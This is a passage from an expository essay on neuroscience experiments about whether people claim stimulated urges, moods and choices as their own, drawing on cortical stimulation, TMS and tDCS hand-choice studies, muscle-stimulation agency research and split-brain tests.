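The neuroscientist W. R. Klemm objected in *Free will debates* (2010) that nobody had tested whether people can distinguish a feeling of intention caused by stimulation from an intention they form themselves. He argued that stimulated feelings are a guide to how real intentions work only if people can't tell the two apart. He also suggested that the parietal cortex might only register urges that begin elsewhere. In that case, the current would have produced the feeling of an urge without the urge itself, and the patient would be sincerely claiming an intention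 that his brain had not otherwise formed.

No experiment has answered Klemm directly, but patients' reports offer a partial answer. The parietal patients knew that surgeons were stimulating their brains, yet the answers that Yong and Discover quote describe the desire as the patient's own. Delgado's patient also knew he was being stimulated, and he blamed the doctor's electricity for his fist. The parietal patients could likewise have attributed their desire to the stimulation but didn't, which is some evidence that it didn't feel imposed. The evidence isn't strong, because a patient who says "I had a desire" may just be describing what he felt, and might have added "but it came out of nowhere" if anyone had asked.

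A simple experiment could properly test whether patients can tell intentions caused by stimulation from their own. A patient with electrodes in place would be free to form an intention to move a finger whenever she liked, without moving it. The surgeon would stimulate on some trials and only pretend to on others. Each time she felt an intention, she would say whether she thought the current had caused it. If she attributed 80% of her intentions to the current during real stimulation and 20% during sham trials, she could tell the two kinds apart fairly well. If the percentages were equal, she couldn't. Some intentions during real stimulation would be her own, but the sham trials would show roughly how many to expect. Patients who keep their electrodes for days, as Fried's did, would have time for the many trials this needs.

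Klemm was concerned with free will. His objection matters less for self-attribution, because a person can know where an urge came from and still consider it their own, as the smoker can with his craving. A patient might learn to recognize stimulated desires because they arrive in an odd way, and still call them hers. The test would show whether she can identify an urge's source, but someone would also have to ask her whether she wanted to move to find out whether she considers the urge her own.

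## When do patients give their own reasons for a stimulated act?

The man who felt a desire to roll his tongue didn't say why he wanted to, but Delgado's patient, who said he was looking for his slippers, gave a reason every time. Delgado stimulated the front part of the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres deep in the brain, which set off the patient's slow, orderly searching movements. He repeated the stimulation six times over two days, with much the same result.

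Delgado quotes four of the man's answers to the question "What are you doing?" Besides the slippers, the man said that he had heard a noise, that he was restless, and that he had been looking under the bed. The last of these only describes the movement. The current may have made him restless, so that answer could be true. The slippers and the noise are better candidates for confabulation, because he gave a goal and an outside event as reasons, and as far as we know neither had anything to do with why he moved.

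The man's answers varied, which counts somewhat against Delgado's worry that a hallucination came first. If the current had produced a phantom noise, we would expect him to mention a noise each time, because the electrode and the movement stayed the same. It is easier to suppose that he explained the same movement with whatever was plausible at that moment. But current in a bundle of fibres may affect many distant areas, so it could have produced different experiences on different occasions.

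The current may also have made the man want to look around without giving him anything to look for. Delgado had seen something similar in a cat whose hind leg rose under stimulation. The cat was calm while its leg went up, but it stopped purring and struggled if someone held the leg down. Delgado took this as a sign that the current had produced a desire to move as well as a movement. If the same was true of his patient, the man really did want to search and was wrong only about why.

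This case comes from a single patient. Delgado doesn't mention sham trials or say whether the man knew when the current was on. He notes that doctors had reported very few such complex stimulated movements in people. Stimulation of the temporal lobe had made some patients fumble with the surgical drapes or try to get off the operating table. They usually didn't remember doing it afterwards, so they could hardly be expected to give reasons for it.

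### What was so funny?

In 1998, Itzhak Fried described in *Nature* a patient who gave her own explanation for laughter caused by brain stimulation. His team had earlier mapped urges to move in the supplementary motor area. According to Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor*, the patient was a 16-year-old girl, and Fried was looking for the source of her seizures. Whenever he stimulated one small area of her left frontal lobe, she began to laugh.

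She laughed and felt gleeful. Each time, Fried asked her what was so funny, and she named whatever she was looking at. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, she found the wall hilarious when she was looking at it. When she was looking at the surgeons, she told them, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

The usual reading is that the current caused a general feeling of amusement, which her brain then attached to the nearest object. If so, her remark was partly true. She was amused, and the surgeons probably did look funny to her, just as an ordinary remark can seem hilarious to someone already giggling. But she was wrong to suggest that the surgeons had caused her amusement. The current kept working even though the object changed from one stimulation to the next, so no particular object was necessary. She might have suspected the electrodes, since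 her brain was being tested at the time, but her answers were about what she saw.

Delgado's patient explained a movement by giving it a goal, finding his slippers, whereas the girl had to explain a feeling of amusement. People are rarely amused at nothing, so it is natural to look for something funny.

Other patients have laughed under stimulation without attributing it to anything. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations* (Sugano, da Silva Costa and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which current in part of the anterior cingulate cortex gave patients an urge to laugh together with a sensation of joy. These patients felt merriment, as Fried's patient did, but described the urge as uncontrollable and inexplicable.

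Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006), in *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, stimulated the right cingulate gyrus of one patient, who smiled and laughed without feeling amused. At low voltages only the opposite side of the face smiled, and the smile spread to both sides as the stimulation grew stronger. This case resembles the closing fist of Delgado's other patient more than the girl's laughter, because the movement came without the feeling that normally goes with it.

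Sugano and colleagues cite an earlier survey of stimulation studies that sorted these responses by location. Laughter with mirth came from sites such as the lower left temporal lobe, the left inferior frontal gyrus and the nucleus accumbens, a small, deep brain structure involved in reward. Laughter without mirth came from the supplementary motor area and the premotor cortex, which help prepare movements. But the feeling doesn't depend only on location. In one series of patients who laughed when surgeons stimulated the front of the cingulate cortex, only half reported joy.

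Patients might infer from their own laughter that they are amused, which would make the amusement itself a kind of explanation for the laughter. *Probing the happy place*, Mills's commentary on laughter studies, describes an analysis of 25 patients who laughed when their cingulate cortex was stimulated. In most cases, they felt mirth before they laughed. In those cases, they can't have inferred the feeling from the laughter, though they might have inferred it from some earlier change in the body.

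### Feeling happy and not inventing a reason

The most detailed record of a stimulated mood comes from a 23-year-old woman with epilepsy. *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy* (Bijanki, Manns and Inman, 2019) describes the effects of stimulating her left cingulum bundle, a tract of fibres that runs alongside the cingulate cortex. The experimenters gave her current for five seconds at a time, raised the strength in steps, and included sham trials with no current. They knew which trials were shams, but she didn't.

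| Current | What she did and reported |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mA | She felt nothing |
| 1.0 mA | She smiled and chuckled because she "can't help it" |
| 1.5 mA | She felt "not in control", as she might during a seizure, but also happy |
| 2.0 mA | She laughed, and the feeling was "more intense, in a good way" |
| None (sham) | She felt nothing |
| 3.5 mA | She laughed and said, "Wow, everyone should have this" |

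The same burst of current produced a smile, which she treated as something that happened to her, and happiness, which she treated as her own. "I just feel my face smile and I feel happy," she said, speaking of her face much as the Sydney patients did of their hand when they said that it wanted to move. At the highest current, she was so happy that she wanted to cry.

Although she claimed the happiness as her own, it came as "just a feeling", and she doesn't seem to have invented a reason for it, such as the doctors being funny or remembering some good news. She was able to give reasons for her feelings, though. In a later set of 30-second trials, her relaxation wore off during a sham. She thought of her coming operation, felt anxious, and named the operation as the cause.

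The experimenters then left the current on at 2 milliamperes for 33 minutes, this time with her knowledge. She had been anxious and rather withdrawn, but she began to joke and make eye contact, and she couldn't frown without laughing. When they asked for a sad memory, she recalled the death of her dog and knew that the memory was sad, but added, "I don't feel sad about it right now." She could tell that her smiling was involuntary, but said it was pleasant rather than disturbing.

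Her judgments of other people also changed. In six ten-minute blocks, she looked at photographs of faces and rated the emotion in each one. At 1 milliampere, which she could feel, all the faces seemed happier to her than they did during sham stimulation. At half that current, which she couldn't feel, her ratings still shifted modestly in the same direction. The current changed how other people seemed to her, as it had for Fried's patient, who thought the surgeons were funny, but she never offered the faces as an explanation of her mood. The shift at the lower current should be treated with caution, because it comes from one patient and a few blocks of ratings. If it is real, counting only the false reasons that patients state aloud will miss some of the ways in which they mistake an effect of the current for a fact about the world.

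Electrodes elsewhere in her brain picked up a difference between stimulated and ordinary smiles. After real stimulation, the strength of a slow brain rhythm changed at 43 of 127 recording contacts, compared with seven after sham stimulation. Ten smiles from ordinary conversations on earlier days showed no such pattern. Bijanki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the state her brain was in before each natural smile, so the comparison is rough. It does show that a stimulated smile can look normal while the accompanying brain activity is unusual. It is unknown whether that activity was related to her sense that she couldn't help smiling.

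Two more patients responded similarly to current in the right cingulum bundle. A 40-year-old man smiled at 2.5 milliamperes, reported a better mood at 3 and laughed at 3.5. Sham trials had no effect. A 28-year-old woman also laughed, felt happier and more relaxed, and had less pain. When the stimulation lasted three minutes, she spoke optimistically. She too smiled while describing a sad memory, which she remembered accurately.

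The first patient later received stimulation during brain surgery. She woke on the operating table in tears, but relaxed and began to joke once the stimulation started. She remembered crying with fear and said she now felt comparatively at ease, so the change of mood didn't alter her account of how she had felt before. Four of the researchers are named inventors on a patent application for the technique. Mills found their data compelling but noted that the sample was small. Testing the method's medical promise requires larger trials, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a person can have a stimulated mood without making up a story to explain it.

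### Determined to do what?

People seem to need a story for a motive more than for a mood, because they can be cheerful in general but are usually determined to do something in particular. *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) describes two patients in whom current in the cingulate gyrus appeared to produce determination by itself.

The first patient felt shaky in his chest, and his heart sped up. According to Scientific American's *Will to Persevere Can Be Triggered by Electric Stimulation*, he had a foreboding sense that a challenge was coming, but he felt positive and determined to get through it. He compared it to heading towards a storm, and National Geographic quotes him describing an urge to "push harder". The second patient reported something similar.

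Neither patient was facing a storm, and the first man knew it. He was explaining what the feeling was like. If he had been inclined to make up a reason for the feeling, he could plausibly have said he was thinking about his epilepsy or the operation ahead. As far as the published quotations show, he described a challenge without identifying one.

The controls were good for such a small study. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that the patients felt none of these effects when the experimenters stimulated areas only 5 millimetres away, or when they falsely told the patients that the current was on. The patients evidently knew they were in a stimulation test, and such people may try to be helpful, but believing that the current was on wasn't enough to make them feel determined.

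It is less clear what the current produced first. It might have caused a bodily alarm, with a racing heart and a shaking chest, which the patient interpreted as a sign that something difficult was coming. His sense of challenge would then be more like the girl's remark that the surgeons were funny than it first appears, though much vaguer. Alternatively, the stimulated area may normally help to decide how much effort a task deserves. A researcher interviewed by National Geographic favoured an idea of this sort, linking the patients' foreboding to the burden of making an effort and their determination to the commitment to make it, but he urged caution about the findings. An experimenter could test the two accounts by raising a patient's heart rate some other way and seeing whether he still felt that he had to push on.

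### How far can we trust what patients report?

All these cases depend on what patients say, which would be a serious problem if patients tended to invent experiences to please their doctors. To check whether they do, Fox and Parvizi, in *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain*, reviewed more than a decade of stimulation sessions at one American hospital and found 159 sham stimulations in 44 patients. In each one, the experimenter adjusted the settings and pressed the usual buttons but delivered no current, then asked a question such as "Did you notice anything?"

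Patients reported an effect after 11 of the 159 sham stimulations, or 6.9%. Three quarters of the patients never did, and nobody did it twice. Several of the false reports seemed to be lingering effects of real stimulation moments earlier. For example, two patients who had just smelled something under real current said they still could. IQ scores didn't predict who would make a false report. Fox and Parvizi saw no outright confabulation or complicated stories.

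In one of the 11 mistakes, a patient reported an urge to urinate after a sham stimulation. Fox and Parvizi suspect that the urge was real and that the patient wrongly attributed it to the electrodes. If they are right, the patient disowned an ordinary urge, which is the reverse of what Delgado's patient did. Knowing about the experiment can therefore lead people to disown their own urges, as well as protect them from mistakenly claiming stimulated acts.

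Sham trials show that patients rarely report an experience when nothing has happened to them, but not that their reasons are accurate. In the cases that produced invented reasons, something had happened: the man's body had turned, and the girl was laughing. A patient may reliably report that she is laughing but be unreliable about why. The question also matters, because "Did you notice anything?" allows the answer "no", while "What are you doing?" implies that the patient is doing something.

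Researchers also try to screen out chance remarks by repeating the stimulation. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, which covers 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus in 63 patients, excludes any response that patients reported during a seizure or that didn't recur when the experimenters stimulated again. This rule is sensible for mapping sensations but less suited to studying explanations, because the man with the slippers gave different answers to the same stimulation. Applied strictly to his words, it would have excluded those answers, which are the most interesting part of his case.

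### Living with a stimulated mood

Surgeons usually switch on a mapping electrode for a few seconds, so patients have little time to come up with an explanation for its effects. In deep brain stimulation, the current can stay on for months, but it can still change mood suddenly. Psychiatric Times retells the case of "Ms P", who had lived with Parkinson's disease for 30 years. Ten days after surgeons implanted her electrodes, stimulation on the left side brought on acute depression with thoughts of death. The episode lasted less than ten minutes, too short for a diagnosis of major depression.

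Her doctors tested her again on two days, once 12 hours after her last dose of the Parkinson's drug levodopa and once soon after a dose. They didn't tell her whether the stimulation was real or simulated, which let them separate the effect of the current from the effect of her expectations about a frightening electrode. The original report covers only this one woman.

Simmons and Dashtipour (2015) used a depression questionnaire to measure a similar episode in another patient with Parkinson's disease. They note that depression affects 2 to 8% of patients after deep brain stimulation and normally develops gradually. It only occasionally starts within seconds or minutes and lifts as soon as the current stops.

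The speed of the mood change probably affects how patients explain it. If despair comes and goes with a switch, both patient and doctor can see the connection. If it develops over several weeks, a person with a long, disabling illness has plenty of real reasons to feel low, so her explanation will sound sensible to everybody, including her, and it may be correct. Nobody can easily say how much of a gradual change comes from the stimulator and how much from the illness, so we can't confidently call her account a confabulation.

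Stimulation can also change what a person enjoys. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a 60-year-old who suddenly developed a strong liking for Johnny Cash after doctors stimulated the nucleus accumbens. The pleasure didn't fade with repeated listening. Mantione and colleagues infer that this region plays a part in musical taste, though a single case can't establish that.

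Patients can more easily accept a new taste as their own than a stray movement, because people don't normally have to justify their tastes. Someone who likes a singer can point to the voice and the songs. These reasons accurately describe what the listener enjoys, even if the listener was indifferent before the implant, but they don't explain why the liking began. A patient who learns of the electrode's role might change their explanation of how it began and still enjoy the music.

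Some patients are less comfortable with the change and report feeling estranged from themselves, which is different from telling a surgeon "You did that." A patient who has started to gamble may accept that she placed the bets and wanted to at the time, yet feel that it was out of character. To feel this, she must compare her recent conduct with how she remembers herself, or hear the comparison from her family, and a brief stimulated act such as five seconds of laughter gives her little to compare.

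A patient's belief about what caused a change may also depend on whether she likes it. If her new habits distress her, she has a reason to ask whether the stimulator is responsible, and the doctor can change the settings to find out. A patient with a new favourite singer has no such reason, and may never wonder why her taste changed.

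## Can a choice be steered without the chooser noticing?

A patient who comes to like a new singer after getting a brain implant has little reason to suspect the electrode. A healthy person would have even less reason for suspicion if something tipped a choice between two equally good options. Researchers have tried to tip such a choice with a magnetic coil placed near a volunteer's head. The coil clicks whenever it fires. The click is the signal to raise the left or right index finger, and the volunteer is supposed to choose only after hearing it. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so if a pulse over the left motor cortex sways the choice, the volunteer should raise the right finger more often than usual.

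In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation can influence the selection of motor programmes*, Ammon and Gandevia (1990) used single pulses too weak to make anyone move. People preferred one hand when the coil was over the front of the head, but not when it was over the back. The direction of the current in the brain determined which hand they preferred. Ammon and Gandevia concluded that a pulse can alter the planning of a movement without causing one.

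Two years later, *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1992) compared pulses over the motor area with pulses over the prefrontal cortex and pulses fired away from the head. Only pulses over the motor area affected people's choices, making them more likely to choose the hand opposite the pulse. This happened mainly when they responded in under 200 milliseconds, and the pulse had no effect when they took between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds. The volunteers were unaware of the bias, and Brasil-Neto and colleagues concluded that outside stimulation can influence how a movement is prepared "without disrupting the conscious perception of volition".

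Nobody noticed the bias, but that doesn't show that the steered choices felt free. A bias shows up only over many trials, so a woman who raised her right finger 30 times in 50 instead of 25 would have to keep count to notice it, even if some of those movements had felt odd. To learn whether the choices felt free, the experimenters would have to ask participants after each movement and compare the answers for real and sham pulses.

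The bias was also small overall. Responses faster than 200 milliseconds made up only 7% of the trials with a pulse over the motor cortex. Even if people had used the hand opposite the pulse in all of those trials and split the rest evenly, they would have used that hand 53.5% of the time instead of 50%.

The pulse might also have changed how fast people moved without changing which hand they chose. Suppose a volunteer makes 1,000 choices, 500 with each hand, and the pulse speeds up the opposite hand. The 70 fastest responses might then include 50 from that hand and 20 from the other, a strong bias even though the pulse changed no choices. Among the 930 slower responses, the opposite hand's share would be about 48%, which is hard to tell from an even split.

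### Repeating the experiment

Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, tried to reproduce both results with 11 right-handed volunteers. They worried that knowing where the pulse would land could have influenced people's choices in the 1992 experiment, because its experimenters had moved the coil to a new place before each pulse. Sohn and colleagues instead fixed a coil on each side of the head and fired one or the other at random. In the first experiment, they fired half the pulses into the air and set the strength 5% below the level that reliably produces a small muscle response. In the last, they fired a third into the air and set the strength 5% above that level.

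| Where the pulse went | Strength | Trials | Choices of the opposite hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 5% below threshold | 470 | 45% |
| Air | 5% below threshold | 464 | 47% |
| Motor cortex | 5% above threshold | 508 | 48% |
| Prefrontal cortex | 5% above threshold | 510 | 46% |
| Air | 5% above threshold | 517 | 48% |

People slightly preferred the hand on the same side as the coil, even when the pulse went into the air, so the magnetic field can't have been the reason. The fast responses showed no bias towards the opposite hand either. With the weaker pulses over the motor cortex, people chose the opposite hand in 53 of 119 responses (45%) made within 200 milliseconds. With that many trials, the bias would probably have been visible if they had chosen that hand 60% of the time or more, but not if they had chosen it only a few points more than half the time.

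The other experiment copied Ammon and Gandevia's set-up, with a large round coil over the middle of the head. Some of the responses in 1990 had come two to five seconds after the pulse, making it doubtful that the pulse had directly caused them. Sohn and colleagues excluded any response slower than a second and found only that their right-handed volunteers favoured the right hand. They suggest that a preference for the dominant hand explains why left-handers had behaved differently in 1990. But such a preference wouldn't change when the current was reversed, so it doesn't fully explain the earlier result.

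Mark Hallett was an author of both the 1992 paper and the 2003 failure to replicate it. He tried again in Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019), *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, this time with a weak, steady current through the scalp, which makes nerve cells more or less ready to fire. The researchers placed an electrode over each motor cortex, intending to make one more excitable and the other less so. When an upward arrow appeared on a screen, volunteers moved whichever index finger they liked. The current ran at 1.5 milliamperes for 15 seconds at a time, long enough for two choices, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which choices would come with real current.

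Thirteen adults took part, but three had followed a sequence or let an earlier instruction decide for them, which left ten. The current had no significant effect on the group's choice of hand (p = 0.615). Two of the ten did change their preference significantly, but if the current did nothing, two or more of ten people would show such a change about 9% of the time.

This null result is weaker evidence than the one from 2003. Thirugnanasambandam and colleagues didn't measure whether their current had changed the motor cortex, and they acknowledge that an earlier study with the same electrode placement and four-second bursts found no change. They also estimate that they would have needed 23 people to determine whether the current weakened the usual preference for the right hand.

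Their paper sums up earlier work as showing that pulses over the motor cortex can't alter a choice without interfering with the sense of volition. Sohn and colleagues didn't find this. They found no change in people's choices and didn't measure the sense of volition, so their experiment can't show what a steered choice would feel like.

Other parts of the brain may be better targets. Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, asked 16 people to reach for targets with either hand, and found that current over the parietal cortex on both sides biased which hand they used. The paper also cites evidence that a single magnetic pulse over the left parietal cortex, just before a reach, makes people less likely to use the right hand. Intervening earlier would plausibly work better, because the choice may already be made by the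 time the motor cortex sends its command.

The evidence no longer supports the 1992 claim that a pulse over the motor cortex sways which hand people choose. The accompanying claim, that people can't feel such an influence, is untested, because the experiments that looked for it most carefully found no influence for anyone to feel. Writers on free will often miss this. Liljenström, for instance, cites both early studies as evidence that magnetic pulses can induce conscious will, and doesn't mention the 2003 result in that discussion.

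### Giving reasons for a nudged choice

People rarely have a reason for raising one finger and not the other, so the task can't show whether they would invent a reason. Lawson, Spivak and colleagues (2023), in *Alterations in Brain Activity Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, gave 17 people a choice that invites reasons, between two nearly identical pictures of a dull object, such as a paper clip or a pen, shown side by side. People pressed a key with the left hand for the left picture and the right hand for the right picture, then had five seconds to explain their choice.

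Before the pictures appeared, people received five minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the motor cortex on one side of the brain. Such pulses tend to reduce activity in the area beneath them. If reducing activity on the left made the right hand less ready to act, people should choose the left picture more often. After pulses on the left, they chose it in 356 of 595 trials, compared with 290 of 595 after sham pulses. After pulses on the right, they chose the right picture 347 times, compared with 277 after sham pulses.

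When explaining their choices, participants mentioned colour, size, shape and texture about as often after real pulses as after sham ones, and they were no more likely to say they weren't sure. If the pulses did change some choices, some people cited the colour of a paper clip to explain a choice they would not have made without the pulses.

We can't identify which explanations were wrong. The difference between 356 and 290 is 66 choices, or about one in nine. The other left-hand choices would presumably have happened anyway, and people may have made them for the reasons they gave. Even in a steered trial, a man who says he liked the darker pen may really like it, and he would be wrong only in thinking that this was enough to determine his choice.

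The bias itself is also less certain than it looks from the numbers. The coil made its noise on one side of the head, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that the sound could have influenced the volunteers, though they think it unlikely. In the sham condition the coil was at the top of the head, so the volunteers may have been able to tell real from sham. This was a pilot study, and its main finding concerns the same brain area where Sohn and colleagues found no effect, although they used a single pulse rather than five minutes of repeated pulses.

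### When did I decide?

Other experiments have changed when people think they made a choice without changing the choice itself. Participants do the same kind of clock task as in the binding experiments but report when they first became aware of intending to move, as in the physiologist Benjamin Libet's 1983 study. They usually report a time about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007, *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*) gave people a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area after they had moved. The pulse made them report an earlier time for their intention and a later time for their movement. The shift was about the same whether the pulse came immediately after the movement or 200 milliseconds later. Control experiments showed that the effect depended on where and when the pulse was given. A pulse can't change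 when an earlier intention occurred, so Lau and colleagues concluded that the brain's estimate of when an intention began depends partly on activity after the act.

A sound can interfere with the same judgment. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Banks and Isham in which people pressed a button and heard a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds later. The tone made them think they had pressed the button later than they had, and it also changed when they reported having intended to press it.

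In *Modulating Conscious Movement Intention by Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, Douglas, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) changed when people reported intending to move without changing the timing of the movement itself. Twelve volunteers received 20 minutes of weak current or a sham, and began the clock task about 24 minutes after it ended. After real current over the motor cortex, or over the angular gyrus in the parietal lobe, they reported intentions 60 to 70 milliseconds earlier than after the sham, but their muscles became active at the same point before each click. Stimulating the motor cortex can therefore change what people report about a decision, even if it can't change which hand they choose.

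This evidence doesn't show that people make up their intentions afterwards. Someone who misremembers when they posted a letter still meant to post it. Liljenström points out that the experience of willing something is much weaker and more abstract than seeing or hearing, and that people can be unsure whether they willed an action. The experience may be too imprecise for people to time its start to within a few hundredths of a second. They could work out an answer from the available evidence, including when they felt the finger move.

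Misjudging when an intention formed can still change who seems to have acted. *The Feeling of Volition as a Retrospective Observational Inference* (Wu, 2019), a conference abstract, describes asking people to relax and then flex a thumb whenever they chose. Sensors detected the first activity in the thumb muscle and immediately triggered a magnetic pulse that made the thumb twitch. In many cases, people said that the click and the twitch had come before their own decision. Some felt as if the machine had read their mind and acted just before they could. But the machine couldn't fire until they had begun to move, so they were giving it part of the credit for an action they had started themselves.

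### A machine that moves first

Electrical stimulation of the muscles can cause the opposite mistake. Electrodes on the skin of the arm make a finger or hand move, and people usually feel that the machine did it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) looked for a way to speed up people's reactions while preserving their sense of agency. They asked people to react to a visual signal, then stimulated their muscles after the signal appeared but before they would have moved unaided.

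The timing of the stimulation mattered. For the public demonstration described in *Demonstrating preemptive reaction*, Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes (2019) set it 160 milliseconds after the signal, which made people about 80 milliseconds faster while they kept a sense of agency. The original paper claims only that the method doesn't "fully" compromise that sense. Kasahara's laboratory, Sony CSL, explains on its project page that users feel they started the movement when they and the machine move in the same way.

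The right moment to stimulate the muscle differs from person to person. *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* reports on 13 people, whose average reaction time without stimulation was 238 milliseconds. The experimenters varied the timing of the stimulation from 200 milliseconds before each person's usual reaction to 100 milliseconds after it, and recorded reaction speed and sense of agency on every trial. From these they calculated a "sweet spot" for each person, which ranged from about −4 to 122 milliseconds. A single setting would have been too early for some people and too late to help others.

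In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) let people choose when to move, because reacting to a light leaves little to decide. Volunteers held a switch down with one finger, lifted the finger when they liked, and pushed again as fast as they could. Lifting the finger triggered the muscle stimulation, so it came only after the person had begun to move. Nagai and colleagues tested six timings on 17 people and found one that sped up the push while people still felt that they were doing it.

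Their results also give a reason to be careful with intentional binding as a measure. In an earlier experiment, 48 people heard a tone as coming early after a willed push, after a push forced by the machine, and even after a tingle that caused no movement. Only the judged time of the push separated willed from forced movements, and the result for forced movements narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0503).

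The people in these experiments were mostly right to claim the movement. They had decided to press, and the machine produced the movement slightly sooner than they could have. This is close to Roskies's example of a neuroscientist who relays a man's decision across a break in his brain. Their mistake, if they made one, was about whether they or the machine acted first, and the difference was less than a tenth of a second.

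Claiming a movement that one had decided against would be a much greater mistake. In *myo action*, slides for a talk on a newer system, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier systems that fire on a visual signal, because these move the arm even if a player decides at the last moment not to hit the ball. The newer system reads the muscles first and speeds up only what the user has begun to do. Delgado's patient who couldn't keep his fingers straight suggests that people wouldn't accept a movement they had decided to withhold. But his struggle against the stimulation lasted for seconds, and nobody knows how short the gap between deciding and moving would have to be before a person stopped noticing that the movement went against the decision.

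### Is the feeling of freedom a superstition?

In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) propose that the feeling of choosing is learned by mistake. Their paper presents a hypothesis and no new data. They assume that earlier causes determine every decision and ask why we would feel free if that were so.

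Kansala and colleagues base their answer on a 1948 experiment in which the behaviourist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did. Each bird began to repeat whatever it had been doing just before the food came. One might turn in circles and another swing its head, as if this produced the food. The researchers suggest that something similar happens in the brain. Activity in areas that prepare a movement lets the brain predict it, and the movement then follows. The match between prediction and result may be rewarding, probably through the chemical messenger dopamine. After many repetitions, the person comes to experience the prediction as a decision that caused the movement.

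A weakness of the comparison is that the pigeon's turning did nothing to bring the food, which is why we call its behaviour superstitious, whereas preparation in the brain does cause the movement that follows. Someone who learns to connect the two has learned something true. He would be wrong only if he believed that the *conscious* feeling made a difference beyond that made by the brain activity that goes with it, and Skinner's birds provide no evidence about whether it does. The authors accept that their model is unnecessary if conscious intentions do have causal power.

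They also rely on the 1992 hand-choice experiment, which they describe as reliably controlling people's movements through stimulation the volunteers received "unwittingly". They don't mention that Sohn and colleagues failed to reproduce it. The volunteers also must have known they were being stimulated, since the click of the coil was their signal to move. The rest of the hypothesis could hold without this experiment, but it was the most direct evidence offered that one person can control another's action while the other still feels free.

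An experiment could test whether the sense of agency is learned from a history of matches between prediction and movement. If it is, it should fade gradually when the matches stop, much as a trained animal slowly stops pressing a lever that no longer brings food. If the brain instead checks each movement against its prediction as it happens, a mismatch should disrupt the feeling at once, and the next good match should restore it. A muscle stimulator could produce mismatches for an hour or more, with participants rating the feeling after each movement. Results from stimulation experiments so far tend to support the second account, because the same person's sense of agency can come and go with the timing of the current. But those experiments were brief and weren't designed to detect slow learning.

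## Why do split-brain patients explain acts whose cause they cannot see?

In stimulation studies, a current or magnetic pulse acts on the patient's brain from outside, whereas in split-brain tests the cause of the act is a written instruction or a picture. The patient takes it in and responds in the ordinary way, but with only half of his brain.

### Showing something to half a brain

Whatever a person sees to the right of where they are looking goes first to the left hemisphere, and whatever they see to the left goes first to the right hemisphere. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum quickly shares this information between the two. Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, cut the callosum in cats and monkeys, along with the crossing where fibres from the two eyes meet, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. After this surgery, an animal that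 had learned a task with one eye had to learn it again with the other.

In people with epilepsy, surgeons left the crossing of the optic nerves intact. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) reports that Sperry's graduate student Michael Gazzaniga therefore flashed pictures to one side of a screen. Each picture appeared for only about a quarter of a second, because both hemispheres would see it if the patient had time to look directly at it.

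Most people speak with the left hemisphere. Split-brain patients can therefore name a picture that appears on the right, but not one that appears on the left. They can still point to a matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) retell this case in *Split-Brain*. Corballis (2010) adds that these patients can't match digits, letters or colours across the two halves of the visual field, or even compare the brightness and size of two shapes.

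### Two sets of answers from one boy

The best-known false explanations came from P.S., a boy who had severe convulsions at about age two that began in his left temporal lobe. He developed normally until he was ten, when the seizures returned and drugs couldn't control them. Surgeons cut his corpus callosum completely in January 1976. Like other split-brain patients, he couldn't speak with his right hemisphere. Unusually, he could understand a good deal of language with it and spell out answers by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand.

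LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used this ability to question the right hemisphere. The examiner asked a question aloud but said "blank" in place of the key words, then flashed those words on the left for 100 to 150 milliseconds. After each trial, P.S. couldn't say what the words were, which confirmed that his left hemisphere hadn't received them.

| Question, with the flashed words in italics | What P.S. spelled |
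|---|---|
| Who *are you*? | Paul |
| Your favourite *girl*? | Liz |
| Your favourite *person*? | Henry Wi Fozi |
| Your favourite *hobby*? | car |
| What is *tomorrow*? | Sunday |
| What *job* would you pick? | automobile race |
| How would you describe your *mood*? | good |

The actor Henry Winkler played Fonzie, a television character P.S. often talked about. When P.S. answered with his left hemisphere, he described his mood as "silly" and said he wanted to be a draftsman.

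LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had its own preferences and plans. They had also asked P.S. to rate words by pointing at a scale. In the first test, he rated 16 words from 1 (good) to 7 (bad), and his ratings were consistently worse when the word was shown to the right hemisphere. About a month later, he rated words such as "Mom", "school" and "Nixon" on a five-point scale of liking. This time the two hemispheres gave the same rating for 12 of the 16 words, and their ratings differed by more than one step only for "dope".

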